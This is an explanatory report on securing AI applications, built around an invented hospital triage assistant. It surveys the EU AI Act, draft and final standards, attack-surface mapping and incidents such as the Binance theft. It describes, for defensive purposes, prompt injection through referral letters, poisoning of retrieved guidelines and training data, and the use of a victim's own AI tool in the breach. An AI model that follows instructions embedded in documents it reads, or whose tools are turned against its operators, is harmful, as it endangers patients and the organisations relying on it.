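# Cybersecurity as a safety requirement for AI applications

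## What cybersecurity means for an AI system in use

Cybersecurity means protecting computer systems and the information in them from attack. For an AI system, this includes protecting how the system behaves. CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), a draft European standard, defines cybersecurity as the activities that keep an AI system resilient when malicious third parties exploit its weaknesses to alter its use, behaviour or performance, or to compromise its security.

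That definition covers only attackers. A hospital or bank has as much reason to worry about a disk that accidentally corrupts a file, or a model whose answers slowly get worse, because the patient or customer suffers the same harm. Engineers long treated accidental faults and attacks as separate subjects. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes how the two research communities converged. Dependability researchers had studied non-malicious faults and security researchers had concentrated on keeping secrets, but both came to see that they had covered only part of the problem.

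### The parts of an AI application

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023), an assessment catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, describes an AI application as a set of layers. The model is the core. Around it are the steps that prepare its input and process its output, and around those is the "embedding", the ordinary software that stores data, activates the model, monitors it for failure and connects it to users and other systems. The catalogue assesses the whole application in its setting, because a sound model can still do damage if the software around it is carelessly built.

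Take a triage assistant in a hospital emergency department. (The hospital and the assistant are invented.) A nurse types in a patient's complaint and vital signs, and the assistant returns a suggested triage level, from 1 for immediate treatment to 5 for a patient who can wait. The department sends it 2,000 requests a day. An application of this kind has the following parts:

- The weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. The assistant runs on an open-weight language model, meaning that its publisher lets anyone download the weights. There are 70 billion of them. At two bytes each they take up 140 GB, in 30 files on the hospital's own servers.
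- The training data, from which the weights came. The hospital has never seen it.
- The system prompt and settings. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, defines a system prompt as predefined input or instructions that guide a model's behaviour. Here it contains the triage scale and the rules for when to call a doctor at once.
- The searchable documents, in this case 40,000 clinical guideline documents. For each request, software looks up matching passages and adds them to the model's input.
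- Stored memory, if the application carries notes over from one session to the next.
- The serving software, which loads the weights, queues the requests and passes text in and out.
- The tools, which are other programs that the model can call. The assistant has a tool that writes to patient records.
- The people who run it, from the administrator with the passwords to the clinician who maintains the guidelines.

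Someone who can change any one of the technical parts can probably change the triage level on the nurse's screen. For most of these parts, they can do so without changing the model's weights.

### Security, reliability and safety

Security engineers aim to protect three properties, which CEN-CENELEC defines using the wording of ISO/IEC 27000, the international vocabulary of information security. Confidentiality means that no unauthorised person, organisation or process obtains information. Availability means that an authorised user can access and use the system on demand. Integrity means "accuracy and completeness".

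Poretschkin and colleagues define integrity differently, as the absence of unauthorised or unintended changes. The two definitions lead to different results if the author of a guideline typed the wrong dose, because the document is inaccurate but nobody has altered it. Their definition is easier to work with when protecting an application, because software can compare a file with its approved copy, although this comparison cannot show whether the approved copy was right.

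Reliability means that a system keeps doing its task to the stated standard, over time and across repeated tries. Avižienis and colleagues define availability as readiness for correct service and reliability as continuity of correct service. If the assistant crashes every hour and restarts after two seconds, it is down for only 48 seconds a day and so is available 99.94% of the time, but it fails 24 times a day. If it runs for fifty weeks without a fault and is then down for two, its availability over the year is only about 96%, though it was highly reliable until it stopped. Language models add a complication because the same description of the same patient can produce level 2 on one run and level 3 on the next.

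In the catalogue of Poretschkin and colleagues, functional safety means protecting the outside world when the application fails in its function, as an airbag protects passengers in a crash, whereas IT security means protecting the application from the outside world. Functional safety therefore doesn't cover harm that occurs when the application works correctly. If a driverless car correctly detects a pedestrian but is too close to stop, the collision falls outside functional safety because the detection system has not malfunctioned. The same would be true in the hospital if the application correctly assigned level 2 to a patient but no doctor was free to see them.

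### One wrong triage level, three causes

A man of eighty arrives short of breath, with a heart attack under way. He should get level 2. The screen shows 4.

An attack on an AI system may leave its weights intact and its servers running normally. For example, an intruder with a stolen password could edit a guideline on breathlessness that the system uses, so that it describes serious symptoms as harmless.

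The cause may also be an accidental fault. For example, an administrator may have installed a settings file from a hospital that numbers its scale the other way round, so that 2 comes out as 4. Avižienis and colleagues call this kind of wrong setting a configuration fault.

Gradual degradation can produce the same 4. Older patients more often have heart attacks without chest pain, and the hospital tested the assistant when fewer of its patients were old. As the population around the hospital has aged, the assistant has made more errors, although no file has changed. Poretschkin and colleagues call this concept drift. The input data or outside conditions change until the application no longer meets its requirements. They reserve "model drift" for a model that continues to learn in use and changes for the worse, which cannot happen here because the weights of the hospital's model are fixed.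 Ordinary software degrades too. Avižienis and colleagues describe "software aging", in which small errors such as unreleased memory and corrupted data accumulate until the program slows down or fails.

They call the cause of any error a fault, whether or not it was malicious, and distinguish faults from errors and failures. A fault can lie dormant until something activates it. It then produces an error, which is a wrong state inside the system, and the service fails only when that error reaches the user. The edited guideline could sit in the collection for weeks before a request retrieved it. No nurse would see anything wrong during that time, so a hospital that relies on user complaints will learn of the break-in late.

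The right remedy also depends on the cause. Restoring last week's copy of the application fixes the settings mistake. After the attack, it helps only if that copy predates the edit, and only until the intruder logs in again. It does nothing about the ageing population, because last week's copy has the same weakness.

### How AI changes the security problem

Much of the assistant's protection comes from measures that would protect any server, such as passwords, software updates and a locked room. CEN-CENELEC leaves these conventional measures out of the draft's scope but states that they still apply. Weak passwords on the guideline folder would make much of the AI-specific security work ineffective.

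A programmer who suspects tampering in an ordinary program can read its source code, but nobody can check a model's weights that way. Reading 70 billion numbers at one a second would take some 2,200 years, and a single number out of context reveals next to nothing. Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* that the usual procedures for software quality control are not enough for AI applications, because these learn their function from data and no one programs it explicitly. They find the problem even harder with foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. It is practically impossible to describe systematically everything a user might put into such a model, so developers compare models on standard benchmarks instead of writing targeted tests. The hospital therefore has to rely on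 indirect evidence, which it can get by testing what the model does and by checking that the files on its servers are the ones it approved.

In conventional software, an attacker who wants new behaviour usually has to change the program. Poretschkin and colleagues note that in an AI application, manipulated data can change the function without any change to the code, an attack known as data poisoning. If the model learns from its users, an attacker may only need permission to send it requests. The hospital's model does not learn in use, but its 40,000 documents go into its input and shape its answers. This undermines the usual way of assigning access rights. A hospital might let dozens of clinicians edit guidelines but would never let them edit program code. Once the assistant draws on those guidelines, anyone who can edit them can change its behaviour almost as if they could reprogram it.

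A language model also receives its instructions and its input together. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts language models with databases. A developer can use a parameterised query to send a database its command and the user's text separately, and the database engine will then never execute the text as a command. A language model instead receives a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), in which the system prompt, the guideline passages and the nurse's notes follow one another, and computes a likely next token from that sequence. It may therefore follow a sentence in a referral letter that is phrased like an instruction, which security specialists call prompt injection. Developers can mark some of the text as data or train the model to give certain instructions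 priority. David C regards these as attempts to impose a distinction that the underlying technology does not make, and thinks there is a good chance that no one will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection, the equivalent problem in databases.

Cryptographers can prove some of their methods secure under stated conditions. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that no comparable proofs exist for the widely used learning algorithms. Developers mostly adopt defences because they appear to work, and a new attack can defeat them.

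### Whether a spoiled system counts as unavailable

Poretschkin and colleagues call an application available if it runs in good time and as intended. It can become unavailable because too many requests overload the hardware, or because it enters an error mode and stops processing requests. They also count an AI application as unavailable if it keeps learning in use and what it learns changes it so much that it loses its original form and quality. Their example is a chatbot that learns from conversation, which users flood with expletives until most of its output is offensive. The chatbot still replies promptly and shows no sign of an error, but it no longer provides the service its operator intended. They cite a March 2016 press report on Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Twitter users had taught to be racist.

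Avižienis and colleagues define availability as readiness for *correct* service, so by their definition a system is in outage whenever it gives incorrect service or none. NIST uses "availability poisoning" for attacks that degrade a whole model until it is unusable. In an early demonstration of such an attack, researchers trained a spam filter on junk mail filled with words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to block legitimate mail as well.

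Still, a nurse who sees a blank screen reaches for the paper triage chart, while one who sees a wrong but plausible 4 may act on it. Although Avižienis and colleagues use "outage" broadly, they distinguish wrong content from a halt, and failures that trigger a warning from failures that do not. In its general definitions, NIST ties availability to timely and reliable access, and it treats an attack that forces the outputs an adversary wants as a violation of integrity. The wide sense of availability also blurs responsibilities. The spoiled chatbot is an integrity problem when classified by its cause, and Poretschkin and colleagues themselves assign the underlying drift to reliability. They also give no general threshold for how much quality an application may lose before it counts as unavailable. Their argument as stated covers only systems that go on learning. The hospital's assistant does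 not, although an edited or outdated document collection could spoil its answers just as thoroughly.

On balance, it seems better to keep "availability" for access and treat the Fraunhofer argument as a warning about how to count. If the assistant responds to all 2,000 requests in a day but 300 of the responses fall below the hospital's standard, its availability is 100%, though it did its job only 85% of the time. An operator who records only availability will miss the 300 substandard responses.

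### When security becomes a safety matter

How much harm an attack can do depends on the application. Poretschkin and colleagues grade AI applications by the worst harm a malfunction could cause, whether it results from an error or an attack. A program that composes music needs little protection. One that moves goods around a warehouse falls in the middle, because a malfunction can be expensive but cannot injure anyone directly. The high grade goes to applications whose malfunction can injure people or cause very high financial damage. Their examples include a diagnostic system that decides on treatment, because patients get the wrong treatment if someone manipulates it.

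Security becomes a matter of safety when an altered or missing output can injure someone or violate their rights. CEN-CENELEC lists fundamental rights, along with safety and health, among the things that attacks on AI systems can harm. This includes cases with no physical injury, such as when a manipulated ranking keeps an applicant from getting a job. Whether an application also carries legal duties is a separate question. With the triage assistant, a false 4 keeps the man with the heart attack in the waiting room, and a false entry in his record can mislead whoever treats him next. A nurse who looks at the patient as well as the screen may catch the error, but at 2,000 requests a day, or more than 80 an hour, some of those checks will be brief.

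Patients can also be harmed when the assistant is unavailable. If it stops working, staff must handle those 80 patients an hour themselves, possibly with fewer people than before the hospital bought it. Security measures can also make the assistant unavailable. A rule that locks an account after five wrong passwords protects patient records, but it can also lock a nurse out of the assistant during an emergency.

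## Finding out which laws and standards apply

For an operator in the European Union, the first text to check is the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (AI Act, 2024), whose security rules apply to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as recruitment and border control. It is also high-risk if it is a regulated product that needs a third-party assessment, such as many medical devices, or a safety component of one. Most of the duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. An organisation that only uses a system in its work is a deployer and has fewer duties.

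Technical standards are voluntary, but some carry legal weight. Once the European Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities start by assuming the provider has met the legal requirement the standard covers.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

The central requirement is Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must keep all three at an appropriate level throughout a system's life and state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 15* page has the full text.

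Paragraph 4 deals mainly with accidental faults. A high-risk system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies inside it or in its surroundings. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. Because the wording is "may", a provider does not break the law merely by lacking a backup system, but it would have to show that its system is as resilient as possible in some other way. If a system keeps learning in use, the provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs become input and distort later outputs.

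Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75* describes a fail-safe plan as a mechanism that lets a system safely interrupt its operation when it meets certain anomalies or goes outside set limits. For the triage assistant, this might mean showing no level if the search through the guidelines fails. Patients would keep arriving, but paragraph 4 contains no rule on how staff should carry on without the assistant. A robustness guideline from AESIA, the Spanish agency that supervises AI, has a chapter on redundancy and backup plans.

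Paragraph 5 deals with attackers. Providers must make a system resilient against unauthorised third parties who exploit its vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the following:

- data poisoning, which the Act describes as manipulation of the training data set
- model poisoning, or manipulation of pre-trained components used in training
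- inputs designed to make the model err
- attacks on confidentiality
- model flaws

This list does not fit the hospital exactly. If an intruder edits a guideline, the assistant's outputs change, so the general duty applies. But the guidelines are not training data, because the assistant only looks them up. A clinician who misuses a valid password is a harder case, because it is debatable whether an employee counts as an unauthorised third party. The hospital should not assume the list covers every threat.

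### When the duties begin

Nobody has to comply with Article 15 yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems without changing the wording of Article 15. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems with a purpose listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. Legislators postponed them because the standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

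A provider that puts a system into service before the relevant date can keep supplying the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design, in which case all of them apply. This could discourage improvements. For example, a hospital might put off replacing an ageing model because the replacement would probably count as a significant change. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, a legal update, also says it is unclear whether the postponement covers operators that are public authorities, which would matter to a public hospital.

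The requirements for regulated products may also shrink. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal or better protection, so that providers do not have to comply with the corresponding parts of the AI Act.

### The route through the Cyber Resilience Act

Some providers can meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 through another law, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act. That law sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", which broadly means hardware and software on the EU market. A high-risk AI system that falls within it and meets its essential cybersecurity requirements also counts as meeting those of Article 15. This rule was in the Cyber Resilience Act from the start, and the European Union copied it into the AI Act in 2026 to make it more visible.

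The rule's main limit, restated in recital 19 of the 2026 regulation, is that it applies only to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act covers the requirements in question. The manufacturer also has to assess risks specific to AI, so an assessment limited to passwords and software updates would not be enough. According to recital 51 of the Cyber Resilience Act, the assessment should take account of attempts to alter an AI system's behaviour, including data poisoning and adversarial attacks, and of risks to fundamental rights where relevant.

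The route also covers only cybersecurity. Accuracy and the resilience to faults in paragraph 4 remain separate duties, and the provider normally still follows the AI Act's assessment procedure. The route therefore saves a manufacturer some duplicate paperwork but little of the security work. Standards for it are only beginning to appear, with the first published on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

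### The draft standard prEN 18282

Article 15 does not define an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard to fill the gap. Under the May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), a provider first describes the circumstances in which the system works and the assets that need protection. The provider then identifies vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks are relevant, selects measures, tests them and documents the result.

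The chapter on measures follows paragraph 5 of Article 15 closely. It takes the five items on the Act's list in turn and has a subclause on each for prevention, detection, response, resolution and control, which makes 25 in all. "Control" here means limiting the consequences of an attack over time. To deal with a tampered guideline, for example, the hospital could:

- prevent the edit by restricting who can make one
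- detect it by comparing the files with approved copies
- respond by taking the collection out of use
- resolve the problem by restoring the approved text
- control the damage with a fixed rule outside the model that sends every patient with certain vital signs straight to a doctor

CEN-CENELEC define data poisoning more broadly than the Act does. Their definition includes poisoning of data that a system retrieves while in use, so it covers the hospital's 40,000 guidelines. Their definition of prompt injection covers instructions that an attacker types in or hides in a document. However, the clause on threats specific to generative AI is at most about a page long, in a document of more than 50 pages.

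Because the draft leaves conventional IT security to other standards, a provider could follow the finished text fully and still be vulnerable to an attacker with a stolen password. The presumption of conformity would probably not help the provider much in that case, since Article 15 covers all of a system's vulnerabilities, not only the AI-specific ones that the draft addresses.

prEN 18282 has no legal weight yet. It entered enquiry, the stage at which national bodies collect comments, on 7 May 2026. In June, the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) listed a forecast publication date of 12 January 2027. The German comment period ended on 15 July, according to DIN (2026), the German standards body. The standard still has to go to a formal vote, and then the Commission has to cite it.

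Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported on 2 December that EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI Act standard the Commission had cited. Its enquiry began on 30 October 2025 (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN 18286*, 2025), so getting from enquiry to citation took about 13 months. At the same pace, the Commission would cite the cybersecurity standard around June 2027, six months before the first deadline.

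### Whether justified alternatives are a loophole

CEN-CENELEC allow a provider to depart from a technique that is "not reasonably attainable". The provider can use alternative measures if it can justify them in its technical documentation.

David C doubts that anyone will find a complete fix for prompt injection. If a standard required one, no application built on a language model could comply. The hospital also cannot screen training data it has never seen, but it can test the model for suspicious behaviour, and a sensible standard would accept that instead.

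The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act takes a similar approach. Recital 55 lets a manufacturer justify leaving out a requirement that does not fit its product. But if the manufacturer has identified a related risk, it should address that risk by other means, such as limiting the product to trusted environments or informing users.

The weakness is that the provider both decides what is attainable and writes the justification. For most Annex III systems, it also carries out the conformity assessment, because outside assessors currently have a role only for biometric systems. An authority can examine the documentation later, but by then someone may already have been hurt.

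Outsiders also find it hard to follow how such clauses are developed. DIN charges at least €149.80 for the draft. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The permission seems right on balance, because a standard that demanded the unattainable would encourage providers to pretend to comply. But it will become a loophole if "not reasonably attainable" comes to mean "expensive" and nobody checks whether the substitute achieves the original goal. According to its scope statement, the draft contains objective criteria for judging whether a measure achieves its goal, and assessors should apply them to alternatives too. Without waiting for the authorities, a buyer can ask the provider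 which techniques it left out, what it did instead and how the substitute performed in tests.

### ETSI EN 304 223

An operator that wants a finished standard today can use EN 304 223, which the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) adopted in December 2025. Its 13 principles are spread over five phases, from design to end of life. The standard is voluntary and does not yet give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

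For most principles, ETSI names the groups mainly responsible. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System operators build it into their infrastructure and maintain it. Data custodians control who may use the data and look after its integrity. One organisation can hold several of these roles. The hospital runs the assistant and manages the guidelines, so it is a system operator and a data custodian. If it adapts the model or builds the application around it, it is also a developer.

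In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement, which an organisation claiming conformity must fulfil if it applies to them, and "should" marks a recommendation, which they can decide against. The standard requires developers to release cryptographic hashes (short file fingerprints that change if any bit of the file changes) for the model components they pass on. It requires operators to log what the system and its users do, but only recommends that they analyse those logs for anomalies. An operator could therefore conform even if nobody has read the logs that record a break-in. The standard also only recommends keeping a log of changes to the system prompt.

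The rules on recovery also mix requirements with recommendations. Operators shall adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI systems, and shall create, test and maintain a recovery plan for the AI system itself. But they *should*, rather than shall, ensure that they can restore a known good state, meaning a saved and checked version of the whole system. The testing requirement partly covers this, because it is hard to test a recovery plan without restoring something. However, a hospital could pass its own test by restarting the assistant from last night's backup with the tampered guideline still in it. Any operator whose system can injure people ought to treat this recommendation as a requirement.

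Some of the firm requirements are demanding. Operators must test a system before they deploy it, and must rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use, so the hospital cannot rely on the publisher's test results alone. They must also give the AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems. The hospital therefore has to decide whether the triage assistant needs to write to patient records and, if so, to which fields.

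### NIST's Cyber AI Profile

The closest American counterpart is the Cyber AI Profile (NIST IR 8596; Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary document that applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework sorts security work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* explains that the draft has a table of AI-specific considerations for each function, with a proposed priority from 1 to 3 for each subcategory.

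The tables cover securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. The hospital mainly needs the first. Borden Ladner Gervais' *NIST Issues Draft Of Cybersecurity Framework Profile For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists safeguards for securing AI systems, including checks on where data came from, protection against adversarial inputs and controls on model configuration.

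The profile is still a preliminary draft. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST planned to publish a fuller public draft that year. But in mid-November, the page for NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments". The name change from "Cyber AI Profile" follows an executive order that, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, directs US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) records that participants at a January workshop had raised the profile's stability over time and the need for consistent terminology.

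### What the texts mean for the hospital

| Text | Stored integrity | Tamper detection | Continuity | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 (applies from December 2027 or August 2028) | Measures against manipulation of training data and pre-trained components, where appropriate | Measures to detect the listed attacks, where appropriate | "As resilient as possible"; backup and fail-safe plans optional | No specific security test; provider must state accuracy |
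| prEN 18282 (draft) | Clauses on data poisoning and model poisoning | A "detect" subclause for each item on the Act's list | Response, resolution and control after an AI-specific attack; ordinary IT recovery out of scope | A clause on security testing, with acceptance criteria |
| ETSI EN 304 223 (final) | Shall track, authenticate and secure assets; developers shall release hashes | Shall keep logs; should analyse them and monitor performance | Shall have a tested recovery plan; should be able to restore a known good state | Shall test before deployment; should use independent testers |
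| NIST Cyber AI Profile (preliminary draft) | Data provenance checks and configuration controls | "Detect" function | "Respond" and "recover" functions | Not a separate function |

If the hospital is in an EU country, the assistant is high-risk because Annex III of the AI Act lists triage systems for emergency patients. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, which Mondaq's *EU AI Act* summarises, classify a system by its intended purpose and state that human involvement has no effect, so the assistant is high-risk even though a nurse has the final say. Splitting it into a search tool and a scoring tool would not change this, because the guidelines treat components with a combined purpose as one system. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, but a tool that influences how long a patient with a heart attack waits is unlikely to qualify.

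The hospital then has to work out whether it is the provider. If a supplier sells the assistant under its own name, the supplier has to meet Article 15, and the hospital should ask for the supplier's documentation. If the hospital's own staff built the assistant around the downloaded model, the hospital is the provider. The amended AI Act then requires a written agreement with whoever supplied the model, covering the information and technical access the hospital needs to comply. Publishers of free and open-source components are exempt from this rule, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A hospital that has only downloaded 30 files seems unlikely to get such an agreement.

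If the assistant is also a medical device, the provider would follow the assessment procedure in medical device law, which would include the requirements of Article 15. The provider could not use the Cyber Resilience Act route, because that law excludes medical devices. The recital that sets out the two starting dates has no rule for a system in both categories, so it is safer to plan for 2 December 2027.

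The hospital has about a year. It can start with the ETSI standard and turn the recommendations on log analysis, prompt changes and the known good state into requirements in its own rules. It also needs a conventional security standard, such as ISO/IEC 27001, for passwords, servers and networks. Once the final version of prEN 18282 is out, the hospital can record, for each of the 25 subclauses, which measure it has taken or why it has used an alternative.

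## Mapping the attack surface and setting limits on risk

An application's attack surface is every point at which an outsider or insider can influence, read or stop it. To find those points, the hospital has to list what it owns, draw how data moves between the parts, and mark who can read or change each one. It also has to decide how much harm it will accept because, as CEN-CENELEC state in their draft, it is impossible to eliminate all cybersecurity risks.

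### Inventory and data flow

ETSI requires operators to keep a comprehensive inventory of their assets, including how these connect to and depend on one another. The weights and the guidelines are easy to remember, but people more often forget the backup copies, the test cases, the logs and the password the assistant uses to log in to the patient records. The inventory should also include unused functions. ETSI's example is a model that can handle several kinds of input in a system that needs only one. If the hospital's model accepts images but the nurses only type text, switching off image input removes an entry point without affecting the nurses' work.

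The next step is a drawing with a box for each asset and an arrow wherever data moves. For a single request, the arrows run as follows:

1. The nurse's computer sends the complaint and vital signs to the serving software.
2. Search software finds matching passages in the guidelines.
3. The serving software joins the system prompt, the passages and the nurse's notes into one text and gives it to the model.
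4. The model returns a triage level and, in some cases, a command for the record tool.
5. The level appears on the nurse's screen, and the tool writes to the patient's record.

The arrows that deserve the closest attention lead from someone with few rights to a component with many. For example, a family doctor's practice has no account at the hospital, but if a nurse pastes the practice's referral letter into the assistant, the letter reaches a model that can write to patient records. Loops also deserve attention because, if the assistant reads old record entries, a false entry it wrote on Monday can come back as input on Thursday, looking like any other medical note.

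A diagram of how an application works usually leaves out the routes that carry no patient data, such as software updates, backups and remote maintenance. One way to find them is to work backwards from the worst outcome. For example, if a seriously ill patient gets a 4, analysts can ask what could have produced the 4, who could have changed whatever produced it, and from which computer.

For the hospital, the result might look like this (the staff numbers are invented):

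| Stage | Asset | Who can read it | Who can change it | What a change could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Training data | The publisher | The publisher; anyone whose text the publisher collected | Plant a hidden weakness in the model |
| Download | Weights (30 files) | Anyone | The publisher, until the download; then 2 administrators | Alter every answer |
| Download | Software packages | Anyone | Each package's maintainers; 2 administrators | Run an attacker's code on the server |
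| Serving | Serving software, system prompt, settings | 2 administrators, 1 developer | The same 3 people | Alter or stop every answer |
| Input | Complaints, vital signs, referral letters | 150 nurses and doctors | The same 150; any practice that sends a letter | Alter one patient's level |
| Search | 40,000 guideline documents | All clinical staff | 60 clinicians | Alter the level of every patient with a certain complaint |
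| Search | Stored memory (switched off) | Nobody | 2 administrators, by switching it on | Carry a false instruction from one patient to the next |
| Tools | Record tool | 2 administrators, 1 developer | The same 3 people; the model decides what it writes | Put false entries in patient records |
| Staff | Administrator passwords | 2 administrators | 2 administrators | Any of the above, except to the training data |
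| Suppliers | Remote maintenance access | 1 maintenance company | The same company | Alter or stop every answer |

Anyone can download the model's weights, so the hospital doesn't need to keep them secret, but an attacker can practice on their own identical copy. Poretschkin and colleagues note that attacks usually succeed more often when the attacker knows the model better.

The table also goes out of date. ETSI requires operators to repeat their threat analysis whenever they introduce or change a setting, so they should review the whole table if they switch on the stored memory.

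### Packages and serving software

The hospital needs many software packages to serve a language model, and most of them are written by people its staff have never met. Each time an administrator updates a package, whoever maintains it can put code on the hospital's server.

Malicious packages can spread before anyone notices. Protos' *Scammers using AI tools to steal crypto via deepfakes and wallet drainers* describes a JavaScript package that posed as a tool for managing stored downloads but was built to empty cryptocurrency wallets. It went up on 28 July 2025 and had more than 1,500 downloads when it was marked as malicious two days later. Attackers also target AI packages. In March 2026 the developers of LiteLLM, a widely used package that routes requests to different models, reported that attackers had published malicious releases under its name, which collected passwords and access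 keys from the machines that installed them. An organisation could have installed one of these releases by updating promptly, as security advice usually recommends.

Serving software can also contain flaws introduced by mistake. In April 2025 the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, disclosed a flaw that let anyone who could reach certain network ports run code on the server. It affected only installations that used vLLM with a data-transfer system called Mooncake. The attacker needed no account, so a list of user accounts would not have revealed this entry point. The hospital should therefore also record which machines can reach the server over the network, and allow as few as it can.

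ETSI requires a risk assessment for every external component. An operator that chooses a poorly documented or poorly secured component must justify the choice in writing, add measures to reduce the risk, and share the justification with users. The hospital can't assess hundreds of packages with equal care, so it would make sense to start with those that run on the same server as the model, because their code may be able to read every patient's complaint.

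### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, partly through the company's own AI tool. The previous record was the $1.5 billion stolen from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026). The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean state hacking unit, and North Korea denied it. The account that follows is Binance's own, from the initial report it published on 3 November. Binance has said that outside security firms will review the attack.

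The attack on Binance began in June, when an engineer who worked on its wallet systems was trying to install an AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software. The security team noticed, replaced his computer and changed the affected credentials. But the incident had already exposed his role and information about his colleagues, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026).

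In September, someone posing as a project director contacted a different engineer through a job-hunting platform. The engineer went through two rounds of interviews, one of them a live video call with a supposed human resources representative, according to The Business Times' *Binance says hackers plotted US$6.3 billion heist for months*. He then downloaded an "assignment" onto his work computer. It contained malicious code that Binance's security software failed to detect.

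On 20 October, working from that machine, the hackers used one of Binance's own AI tools to help take over the computers of two engineers on the wallet team, one of whom had permission to deploy software. Nine days later they used this permission to reach the service that signs transactions, and drained the exchange's hot wallets, which are connected to the internet, for nearly four hours. *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack* (Fakti.bg, 2026) reports that they moved 233 million units of the currency XRP in one four-minute period. Binance halted withdrawals, but the hackers had secured a way to keep transferring funds on the Ethereum network. About $2.85 billion has since been frozen or intercepted, and Binance is covering its customers' losses.

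Goncalo Magalhaes, head of security at the Portuguese firm Immunefi, points out in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) that the company's own systems signed the hackers' withdrawals and that the secret keys controlling the wallets did not leak. A valid signature proves only that the signing service approved what it signed, whether that is a transfer or a model file.

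ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* refers to a flaw in the AI tool, while The Business Times reports only that the hackers used it. The difference matters because a flaw needs to be repaired, whereas a tool that did what its permissions allowed needs fewer permissions.

Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the hack was new because the victim, rather than the attacker, had AI. In his view, the other steps (a tampered package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission) did not require a model. Segal thinks few security experts have asked what hackers can do with the AI tools their victims already run, although the field has spent years asking what hackers can do with AI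 models.

Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, draws a different lesson in The Block's *CZ calls for crypto security alliance as AI-driven attacks accelerate* (2026). He predicts that AI will make hacking faster and argues that companies must use more AI to defend themselves. He may be right about future attacks, but the published account of this one fits Segal's reading better. Better detection might have caught the malicious file, but someone who controlled one engineer's computer could still have reached a service that moved billions of dollars, partly through an AI tool.

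The hospital's drawing has a similar path from a nurse's computer through the assistant to the patient records. An intruder on that computer may be able to get the assistant to write entries that the nurse's own account could not. The hospital can reduce this risk by letting the assistant write only to the triage-level field in the record of the patient the nurse has open.

Segal also points out that such break-ins come to light late partly because an employee who suspects that a job interview was fake can report it only by admitting to having looked for another job on a company computer. He doesn't know whether this played a part at Binance, but he advises employers to promise in advance not to punish anyone for such a report. He also advises running unknown code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards. Both measures are inexpensive, and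 the hospital's developer and administrators could adopt them this week.

### Suppliers with write access

Unlike the outsiders in the Binance case, who had to break in first, a supplier may be able to change an application as part of its normal work. If the hospital rented a model over the internet, the supplier could replace or adjust it at any time, perhaps without the hospital noticing. If the hospital downloaded the weights instead, the publisher could make further changes only through a new version that the hospital installed. Anyone who maintained the serving software or had remote access to the server could still change the application.

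On 25 September 2026, a US federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of the AI company Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was in itself a security risk.

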